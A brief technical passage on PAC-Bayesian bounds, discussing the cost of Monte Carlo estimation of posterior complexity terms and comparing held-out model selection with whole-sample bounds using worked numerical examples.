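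Sampling from the posteriors and computing their complexities is much harder. Catoni notes that Bayesian statisticians have well-established Monte Carlo methods for such distributions, but the complexity requires averaging an exponential whose exponent can be very large. With 10,000 examples, a is about 99 at λ = 1,000 and about 4,900 at λ = 8,192. At the larger value, raising D(θ) by 0.01 multiplies the exponential by e^49, so predictors too rare to appear among the draws can dominate the average. The logarithm of a Monte Carlo average is also biased downward, by Jensen's inequality, so a learner that uses it may claim a proof that the data do not support. Alquier's paper reports no experiments.

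A learner can avoid these calculations by comparing candidates on held-out data instead of the whole sample. Catoni observes that the selection rule works with any bounds on risk differences that hold simultaneously. If 50 candidates are fixed before the learner looks at the held-out data, each prior can put all its weight on its own candidate, so the divergences are zero. With 11 values of η, the numerator is log(50 × 49 × 11/δ), or 13.2. Dividing by the 2,000 held-out examples gives 0.0066, compared with 0.0044 plus the two averages for the whole-sample version. If V is the same, the whole-sample comparison is tighter only when the averages add less than about 22 to the whole-sample numerator. The whole-sample version also allows every candidate to train on all 10,000 examples.
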